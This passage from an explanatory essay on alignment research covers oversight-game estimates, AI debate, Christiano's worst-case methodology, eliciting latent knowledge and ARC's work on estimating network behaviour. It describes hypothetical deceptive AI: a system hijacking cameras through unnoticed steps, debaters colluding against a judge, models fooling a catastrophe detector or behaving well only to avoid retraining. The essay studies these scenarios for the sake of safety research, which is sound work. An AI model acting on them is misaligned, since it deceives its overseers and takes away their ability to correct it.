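They then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. From the fitted trends they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above its overseer in general ability. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80 per cent chance each would all succeed only 51 per cent of the time.

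| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge in debate would score 50 per cent by tossing a coin, so debate's large lead over the rest is smaller than it looks. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Oversight succeeded even less often as the gap grew beyond 400 points. The games were simple, and the opponents misbehaved because they were prompted to, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often real oversight would fail.

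### What debate still assumes

Debate requires a system that can make statements the judge understands and that learns from winning and losing, but it doesn't require attention layers or a readable chain of thought. A robot controller that plans with a world model might need an added language component before it could take part. The AI debaters in the recent experiments were all language models, and Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar architectures, unlike a human and a superhuman AI.

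Training must also bring the debaters close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would achieve this, as it had in Go. But Kenton and colleagues found that a critic could learn to recognise correct solutions but still make slow progress in convincing the judge of the truth. This casts some doubt on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of competing.

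Debate requires a question that breaks down into parts a judge can check. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justifiably confident for reasons they can't set out step by step. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may recognise a disease without being able to prove the diagnosis to a layperson. A model could learn a great deal in the same way, and debate might be unable to elicit that knowledge.

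Finally, the judge must make few errors, and even a low error rate may not be enough. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one correct step in 10,000. An honest argument with a million steps then contains about 100 steps on which Alice would lose, and Bob needs to find only one. Using several judges might help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no group method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. A group also offers little protection if all its members make the same mistake, because a capable debater could learn to exploit it.

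## Can an alignment method be designed against the worst case?

Nobody can check whether the conditions that debate depends on will hold for a system that doesn't exist yet. Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate, has also looked for training methods that would be safe whatever kind of system they produced.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on what neural networks learn in practice and how they generalise. Christiano instead rejects a training method as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it produces such a system, even if the story is unlikely. He also rejects a method that would leave the AI unable to compete with unsafe ones. After rejecting a method, he revises it and looks for another such story.

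In the notation used for debate, he is looking for ∃x ∀y S(x, y), a training method x that is safe in every plausible situation y. A comment on his post compares the search to a technique from programming-language research, which keeps a list of known failures and repeats two steps:

1. Find a method that is safe in every case on the list.
2. Look for a new case in which it fails, and add that case to the list.

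The search ends when step 2 finds no case in which the method fails. For some programs, a computer can prove that no such case remains. Christiano would stop when people who had tried hard could no longer think of one, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

His reasons are partly practical. It is often quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it will usually behave, and very simple imaginary systems are enough for finding failures. A method that has survived a wide range of failure stories also has a good chance of working even if nobody knows what AI will look like or how quickly it will advance.

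Christiano guessed that he had a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. If he failed, he expected to find simple cases in which misalignment seemed inevitable, and these would show what further assumptions a safe method needed. He didn't expect a proof of safety. He thought that even after finding a good method in theory, the practical work left to do would be far greater than the theoretical work.

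### One game from start to finish

The first method in Christiano's post is human feedback. An AI sees through cameras and acts through motors. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the highest rating.

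In the failure story, the first model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans would take over the cameras through steps that the model can predict but no person would notice. For example, the AI might alter some configuration files and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The cameras could then show a world better than any real one, so the search would choose this plan. For the game, the story only has to be consistent with what Christiano knows about the world, though he also thinks something like it is pretty likely eventually.

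The next method gives the raters AI assistants, which point out consequences the raters would have missed. Debate and iterated amplification both work this way. This time the AI has learned physics by using gradient descent to search for a model that fits a huge collection of videos. The model also predicts events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. The assistants can't break the search into parts for people to check, because it is too long to repeat and produces too many intermediate results to store.

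In a comment, alignment researcher Rohin Shah mentions translation as a more familiar example. People who know only one of the two languages have no obvious way to check a translation piece by piece, however well the model has learned both. In the physics case, developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors. If they use it, its plans may depend on off-screen computers taking over the cameras, and the assistants can't tell them whether the plans do.

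Christiano's third method is imitative generalisation. Developers no longer let gradient descent find a model that nobody understands. They search for a description of the world that people can use, which Christiano compares to a reference manual in an interview with Daniel Filan, a podcast host. The description z should be plausible and should help people predict the data D, such as the next frame of a video. In simplified form, the search maximises

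log P(z) + log P(D | z).

The first term is higher for more plausible descriptions, and the second is higher for descriptions that make the observed data more probable. The hope is that people could then use the manual to work out whether someone had hacked a camera.

But suppose the best description covers the world atom by atom and includes a rule for reading the video directly from the atoms. Adding a passage h about which groups of atoms are people wouldn't improve the predictions, so P(D | z, h) = P(D | z). The longer description is less probable, however, so P(z, h) < P(z). The total score would therefore fall, so the search would leave the passage out, and people couldn't tell from the atom-level description whether anyone was alive.

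Christiano then found a contradiction in this story. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. But the method could still fail in the same way if a model represented parts of the world only roughly and used concepts that were lower-level than people's or alien to them. He went back to looking for a better method.

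### A diamond in a vault

In all three stories, the AI's predictions take account of something that people can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, treats this as a problem in its own right, known as ELK. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and generates the video that the camera would show next.

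If a plan would replace the diamond with a fake, the predicted video still looks fine. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without representing the replacement somewhere in its calculations. The task is to train a "reporter", an added component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

Developers can train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on them. A direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If the people who labelled the easy cases made mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when a plan would fool the viewers, which is when people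 most need a correct answer.

Christiano and colleagues state the problem for any architecture, loss function and optimisation algorithm that sets the weights. The finished system must cost about as much to train and run as the original, do the original task about as well, and never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. A solution would therefore cover Mamba and LeCun's designs as well as transformers, but not a hand-written set of rules. It would also require white-box access, because the reporter has to read the predictor's internal calculations.

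The report describes its method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that this world is implausible, but if that fails, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker can win only with a clear failure, such as a reporter that outputs "the diamond is in the room" when the predictor has already computed that it isn't.

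### Three proposals and their counterexamples

One proposal penalises complicated reporters. If E(R) is a reporter's error on the easy cases and C(R) is its complexity, training minimises E(R) + λC(R), where λ sets the size of the penalty. The translator and the simulator both have zero error on those cases, so training selects the simpler one. That might be the translator, because it needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning.

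The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The simulator's complexity depends mainly on how people think, so it stays about the same, but the dictionary grows. If the predictor describes a room in terms of atoms, or the fields that make up atoms, the entry for "diamond" could be more complicated than a model of a person. The penalty would then favour the simulator.

Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, and the simulator seems to need the finished video. The builder therefore penalises reporters for relying on results that the predictor computes late.

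In the counterexample, a robber rigs the camera so that it always shows the diamond. He will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict people's beliefs outputs "safe" and avoids the penalty for waiting.

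The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entries to answer every counterexample posted so far. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000 to 56 of them, including honourable mentions.

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity: training could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Suppose a thief repeatedly tries to cover the camera with a screen that shows a false picture, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second, which fits between two frames of the video. A translator would give almost the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe".

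The counterexample is a predictor that stores facts as sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes the predictor's internal state but can completely change the world that state describes. An honest translator's answers would have to change sharply, so the penalty could favour the simulator.

The Alignment Research Center found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 per cent of the entries. Some of these counterexamples required further pessimistic assumptions about the world, so the better proposals reduced the number of ways to fail. Marks's idea might work well on a real network whose internal states change smoothly with the world, and researchers could test a given network for this property. Worst-case design can't rely on such a test, because the next architecture might be different.

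### Can failure stories become exact definitions?

Christiano's precedent for this way of working is cryptography. In his account, early modern cryptographers also told stories about how someone might learn a secret, and gradually turned them into definitions such as semantic security. Semantic security roughly means that an eavesdropper with limited computing power can learn nothing about an encrypted message except its length. Exact definitions make proofs possible. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues could prove that their backdoor was undetectable because cryptographers had defined exactly what it means to forge a signature.

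There is no comparable definition of what it means for an AI to know something. Christiano and colleagues list conditions that together strongly suggest a system knew its answer was wrong, but don't claim that every case of knowledge meets them. They argue these conditions are good enough for now, because every proposal so far has failed in cases where it was obvious whether the system knew.

Christiano acknowledges that most of theoretical computer science moves to precise definitions much sooner. A theorist can fully specify a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Alignment also differs from cryptography in that cryptographers assume an attacker exists and try to keep them out, while alignment researchers are mostly trying not to create one.

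Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asks why the comparison with cryptography doesn't make Christiano more pessimistic, as it did him, since systems with supposedly proven security have still turned out to have weaknesses. Christiano replies that theorists could usually have described the attacks in advance, and blames the failures on people giving security too little priority. He presents this as his expectation and doesn't work through any cases. If he is right, failure stories could reveal most flaws in an alignment method, but developers would still have to act on them.

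### How strange can a story be?

The game depends heavily on what counts as a plausible story. Shah suggests that one story seems to defeat every method, namely that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a system learns or how these will work in new circumstances. Christiano considers this only the start of a story, because the breaker still has to explain what the system learned, why it did well in training and why it later causes a disaster. He adds details until he finds a contradiction or becomes convinced that someone could fill in the rest.

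Shah likes the approach but doubts that he could apply it, because it requires so much judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, points out that a loose standard of plausibility turns the approach into something like ordinary paranoia, while a strict one reduces it to asking what will typically happen. Christiano thinks the line between plausible and implausible stories needn't be sharp, as long as the best remaining stories become less and less believable. Even so, two careful teams could disagree about whether an alignment method had passed.

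Another objection is that real networks won't reason like the ones in the stories, which simulate physics or deduce conclusions from axioms. Christiano agrees, but expects powerful systems to do some reasoning of this kind, along with much else. He doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning, and he knows of no proposal that works because a system is messy. A larger, messier network is more likely to contain some neurons people can understand, but less likely to be fully understandable.

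This is a good reason to take the stories seriously as warnings, but a weaker reason to reject a method outright, because the method might work on every network that anyone actually builds. In a comment on Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, TurnTrout similarly complains that repeatedly assuming speculative dangers leads researchers into a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space", out of touch with the real problem.

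TurnTrout's example is a network that first learns to imitate people and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. It might come to value diamonds or the reward signal itself. Because of the second possibility, a breaker tends to conclude that simple reinforcement learning won't work. TurnTrout would rather ask which training conditions lead to which result, and he thinks experiments could already remove much of the uncertainty.

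Demski replies that the builder is free to make this argument or to run the experiment. The game can also use probabilities instead of the worst case. If a plan fails only when ten coin tosses all come up tails, the risk is one in 1,024, which may be too high when the result would be a catastrophe. If failure would require billions of tails, people can ignore the risk. TurnTrout then limits his criticism to the way people usually play the game.

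Demski and TurnTrout still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski doubts that results from today's networks will hold for far more capable ones, and compares relying on them to judging the land beyond a hill from the near side. The experiments on Mamba give TurnTrout's view some support, since many findings about transformers carried over to this different architecture. But the Mamba models were no more capable than the transformers, so the experiments did not test Demski's main worry.

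### What the game has produced

Christiano told Filan that some critics expected the search to lead to "years of you going around in circles until eventually you give up". In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

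No proposal from the report or the contest has been shown to work in the worst case. The closest may be a penalty on computation time. This could favor a translator, which can reuse the difficult reasoning the predictor has already done, over a simulator, which has to work out afresh what people would believe. The simulator might still need less computation if the training questions were easy enough, but the report left open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could prevent this.

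The game did produce a clear statement of a problem that other researchers could work on. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes another research group's project to recover what trained models represent without simply asking them. The game also produced counterexamples that don't depend on an architecture. Demski points out that feedback that fits the intended lesson can also fit a different one, which is to model whoever gives the feedback. Designers of an unfamiliar system could check a training plan for this failure before building anything.

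A later paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. In the vault example, perfect feedback gives the translator and the simulator the same score if they behave identically throughout training.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that probably produce an honest system, which might be enough in practice but would fall short of Christiano's original aim. It also doesn't cover training that uses a system's internals. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that information beyond behaviour seemed necessary, so they tried penalties on complexity and computation. The Alignment Research Center has since turned to estimating a network's behaviour from its structure.

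## Can a network's behaviour be calculated from its structure, whatever the architecture?

Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of catastrophe on a random input is then 10⁻¹⁸, so testers running the system on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which would take only about three million runs.

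The example comes from *Competing with sampling* (2025) by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which came to this problem through its search for worst-case alignment methods. ARC wants an algorithm that calculates from a network's weights how often the network will misbehave. Such an algorithm could estimate failure rates too low for behavioural testing to rule out, since n clean runs rule out only rates above about 3/n.

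ARC would use the algorithm during training. Developers would first build a detector C that labels each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or harmless (0), perhaps by having several AI models investigate the output at length. They would then look for the kinds of input x that give the highest average C(M(x)), while training M to minimize that average. Sampling works badly because a whole training run may not include any catastrophes. Even then, a calculated estimate could be above zero, and gradient descent could lower it.

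The estimate would be only as good as the detector, which a more capable model might fool. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to catch such cases by flagging outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason. But ARC researcher Mike Winer concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### The matching sampling principle

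ARC conjectures that for every architecture, there is an estimator that, given a short explanation of the trained weights, predicts the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

To put this in symbols, let M be an architecture, θ its weights and M_θ the resulting network. Let π be the explanation, G_M the estimator and ε the tolerated error. The network's input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The principle holds that for every M there is a G_M such that, for every θ, there is a π at most a constant number of times longer than θ for which, whatever the value of ε,

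E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

and G_M takes time of order Time(M_θ)/ε². E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and remainders, and Var_x is the variance over x. The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have after 1/ε² runs, and the time limit is what those runs would cost.

The context prevents cheating. If an explanation only had to give the network's overall average, it could simply include the answer. A short explanation can't include a separate answer for every possible context, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

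The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of this but gives an example. Suppose an estimator roughly calculates that a network's average output is 0, then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the outputs it has seen and keeps its original guess for all the others. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, but the estimator can't answer 1 until it has that explanation.

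Winer's version of the rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its parts. This would help with deception, because good behaviour on the tested inputs would not be enough to give a model a low estimate.

### Why explanations might exist

ARC is optimistic because when a simple calculation goes badly wrong, something about the system usually explains the error. Take the logical formula (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each x is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so treating the halves as independent gives a 1/16 probability that the formula is true. The correct probability is 1/8, because only three bits need to be 1. The error arises because both halves use x₂. Given that explanation, the estimator can correct its answer without trying any inputs.

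Some facts have no such reason behind them. A circuit with 100 input bits might use only the first ten and, by chance, output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation only needs to identify the ten bits that matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to tell 49 per cent from 50. But an estimator with time to check only half the combinations would do little better than sampling. This is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

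For a real network, the explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC accepts this because another algorithm would use the explanation. Most interpretability research aims for explanations that people can understand, which depends on the network having concepts they can recognise. ARC's approach wouldn't depend on that, so it could in principle apply to a system whose concepts were entirely alien to people.

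An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also conjectures that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that runs alongside it and uses a similar amount of compute. At worst this would roughly double the compute needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Winer thinks watching the training is necessary. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no realistic amount of computation can reveal anything in its code beyond what it does with its inputs. If somebody scrambled a network's weights like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but a record of the training would show each piece of structure as it appeared. Such a record would be little help to a bank that bought a finished model from a dishonest developer.

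### One estimator for every program

The principle covers every architecture but allows each a different estimator, so a new design might still need years of new mathematics. The Alignment Research Center points to one case that would settle all the others, a universal Turing machine, which is a program that can run any other program given its code. It can be treated as an architecture U, with the other program's code as its weights and a limit of a million steps so that every program finishes.

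If researchers had an estimator for U, they could apply it to a network M_θ by translating the network into code θ′ for U, so that M_θ = U_θ′. The translation adds only a fixed amount of code for each architecture, however large θ is. An accurate estimate for U_θ′ is then also accurate for M_θ. The same estimator would work on a transformer, a Mamba model, a hand-written set of rules or a design nobody has thought of yet. It would still need the program's code, a suitable explanation and a mathematical description of the inputs.

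Nobody has such an estimator. ARC thinks estimating the average output of recurrent networks with random weights could be an important step toward one. Recurrent networks apply the same weights repeatedly, and with suitable weights they can carry out any computation. ARC expects them to be much harder to analyse than the networks it has tackled so far, which use each set of weights once.

### Cumulant propagation

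Those networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of many-layered network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each number in the result, such as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for MLPs with random weights. The method uses a given network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

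The method, cumulant propagation, follows statistics called cumulants through the network. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. A toy network with two numbers per layer is enough to see how it works:

1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.
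2. The first layer computes z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.
3. ReLU turns these into a₁ and a₂. The formulas for a normal distribution give each a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34.
4. The next layer computes y = a₁ − a₂, which has mean 0 and variance 0.68.
5. If y were normally distributed, its average after a final ReLU would be 0.40 × √0.68, or about 0.33.

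The true average is 0.28. The estimate is too high because y isn't normally distributed. A quarter of the time, a₁ and a₂ are both zero, so y is too. Including the fourth-order cumulant of y brings the estimate down to 0.31. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of numbers instead of two, which brings the sum much closer to a normal distribution, so a few orders of cumulants describe it almost completely.

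Wu and colleagues choose a maximum order K and update all cumulants up to that order at every layer. The matrix step follows exact rules. For the activation step, they replace ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it well for the values the neuron is likely to receive. They also take extra care with terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When they left out this and one other refinement, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

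### How much faster than sampling?

One run of an MLP with n neurons per layer takes about n² operations, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to bring the squared error down to order ε². Sampling therefore takes on the order of n²/ε² operations in total. Wu and colleagues proved that the basic form of cumulant propagation needs the same order of operations. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly reduces this by a factor of n, to n/ε².

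The proof assumes random, independent weights, normally distributed inputs and a fixed number of layers. It applies as the width grows without limit, and the accuracy is averaged over random networks. The faster result also requires ε² to be no larger than order 1/n². The function applied to each neuron must be a polynomial, which ReLU isn't, though the researchers believe they could extend the proof.

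The tests used ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and compared the method's error with that of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the faster versions of the method did better by a factor of around 1,000. With four, the gain was around 10 to 100 times, and in some cases more than 100. With eight, sampling did better once the method tracked fourth-order cumulants. The comparison also doesn't fully reflect running time, most of which went to minor operations that barely affected the count.

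Rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output equal to the small probability of exceeding 3. Using about as much compute as 5,695 sampled runs, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30 per cent. With that much compute, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695.

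### From random to trained networks

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no hidden plans. Training adds the structure that makes a system dangerous. It can also make high-order cumulants large, which breaks the assumption behind cumulant propagation. The method drops these cumulants because they are usually small in random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes producing good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

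In 2025 ARC reported a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which gradient descent had set only the last layer of weights. Wu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Fischer and colleagues, who used a second-order version of the method to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues themselves trained a small network to imitate a random one by lowering a calculated estimate of the error. This worked, but ordinary gradient descent on samples was slightly more efficient.

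Transformers with random weights were still on ARC's list of open questions in 2025. In his 2026 account, Winer mentions extending the MLP results to transformers as a job for an outside academic. He also acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He thinks good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag".

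ARC has also opened a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it launched in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling. The first networks had 8 layers of 256 neurons. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and the total prize money to over $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The final phase uses 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), so there was no final ranking in early October.

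Between them, the entries that people have described use both approaches. In the 32-layer phase, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than random sampling, including the contest's bonus for using less computation. This entry ran each network on a fixed set of well-spread inputs, so it still judged the network by its behaviour on the inputs tried. In the final phase, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that an entry using third-order cumulant propagation ranked about tenth.

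The change of networks may have helped. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. L/n fell from 1/8 in the 32-layer phase to 1/64 in the final one. But neither entry shows which approach is winning. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, cites an entrant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

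### Facts that have no explanation

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plans. One of his objections uses the language model GPT-2, which continues "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American history and cannot be found by studying the network's weights. An explanation of the network's behaviour therefore has to assume that "Obama" follows "Barack". But if any regularity can be assumed, the explanation could also assume that "the model behaves well whenever it is asked to", and it would then not reveal that a model behaves well only to avoid being retrained.

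Matolcsi also asks how an algorithm would identify which facts are worth explaining. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. An algorithm rewarded for finding deeper reasons could use up its available compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it explained why the model behaves well.

Explanations that refer to goals cause a further difficulty. For example, people expect a shop to have food because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. ARC's explanations would probably need similar steps, but "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" applies both to an AI that guards the diamond and to one that fakes the picture.

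ARC's answers became bolder in 2026. It now expects to explain everything about a system that consists purely of computation. For example, it should be possible to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Only facts about data from the outside world may go unexplained, and the simpler they are the better. An explanation could take it as given that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that a particular model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

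ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. A network with a trillion weights would get a single explanation about as large as the network, built up during training, and the estimator would work out unimportant details when needed. These answers make the goal clearer, but ARC acknowledges that they also make it look more ambitious. They are still plans, and Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on the concrete problems of real-world data. None of the results on random MLPs bears on whether an algorithm can separate facts about the world from facts about the model.

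Another critic considers ARC's work useful but sees little evidence that one theory of this kind should underlie all attempts to explain networks. The critic argues that the successful theories of physics grew out of observations of particular systems, and that ARC should work more closely with researchers who study real networks. An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far and agreed that ARC had sometimes focused on too specific an idea of what an explanation is.

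### What ARC promises about later systems

Matolcsi raised the case of an AI that builds another AI. ARC replied that even a well-aligned system might fail to align its successor. ARC described its agenda as a way to align AI systems in the current paradigm and said it was not promising to align all future ones.

That is much less than the matching sampling principle seems to offer. If the principle is true, good estimates exist for any program, but researchers still have to find the explanations, and ARC is designing its search to follow gradient descent. A system that learned in some other way would need its own explaining algorithm. The principle implies that one exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and researchers might have little time to look.

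Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically, including models trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but puts the odds below even that finding them will take little more compute than training the network.

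He still thinks the work is worthwhile as a backup, because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

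## Can one theory of learning cover every trained system?

ARC hopes to calculate what a trained network will do. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, deals with how learning selects among the many networks that fit the training data. Watanabe's theorems are about statistical models in general, so they don't depend on attention or any other part of an architecture.

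### Why counting parameters misleads

Statisticians traditionally judge a model's complexity by counting its parameters, the numbers that learning adjusts, such as a network's weights. This count is misleading when different parameter settings compute the same function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same result as weights of 1 and 6, because the output depends only on the product of the weights. One number is therefore enough to specify the network's function, even though the network has two parameters.

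Models with this kind of redundancy are called singular, and large neural networks have an enormous amount of it. Parameter counts also don't explain why these networks do well on new data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that large networks can fit even random labels perfectly, so they have more than enough parameters to memorise their training examples.

SLT replaces the count with a volume. Let K(w) be how much worse the parameter setting w does than the best setting, and consider all the settings for which K is at most ε. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

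V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The constant c and the whole number m matter much less.

With one parameter w and K = w², the settings within ε of the best run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With K = w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The second curve is flatter near its minimum, so a wider range of settings is nearly as good as the best. A parameter with no effect adds nothing to λ.

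In an ordinary model, K is shaped like a bowl with a single best setting at the bottom, and each of the d parameters adds 1/2 to λ, so λ = d/2. If the two-weight network's task is to multiply its input by 6, K is proportional to (ab − 6)². The best settings are then all the points on the curve ab = 6, and λ is 1/2 rather than d/2 = 1.

### Accuracy against complexity

Watanabe's main results concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one parameter setting. It starts with a prior, which gives every setting some probability, and raises the probability of settings that predict the data well. The result is called the posterior. The free energy F of a group of similar settings measures how much posterior probability the group receives, with lower values meaning more. After n examples, a group around a solution with average loss L has

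F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. The second arises because, with n examples, only parameter settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest remain competitive. These settings occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

Suppose one solution's loss is 0.001 lower than another's, but its λ is 100 higher. The table compares the more complex solution's gain in accuracy with its penalty for complexity.

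| Examples (n) | Gain in accuracy (0.001n) | Cost of complexity (100 log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,151 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,382 |
| 1.4 million | 1,400 | 1,415 |
| 2 million | 2,000 | 1,451 |

The two are equal when n/log n = 100/0.001, at about 1.4 million examples. With fewer examples, the learner favours the simpler solution, although it is less accurate. The change is abrupt because free energy measures probability on a logarithmic scale. At one million examples the simpler solution has e³⁸² times as much posterior probability as the complex one, and at two million the complex one has e⁵⁴⁹ times as much as the simpler one.

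If the two solutions have exactly the same loss, more data never helps the complex one, because the difference in free energy is 100 log n, which keeps growing.

The learning coefficient λ also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data from the same source. After n training examples, the learner's average error is about λ/n, so a model with a huge number of parameters can predict well if its λ is small. Levine explains that the theorem requires that the model can represent the true source of the data exactly, that the loss is a smooth function of a particular kind, and that n is large.

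### Estimating λ for a trained network

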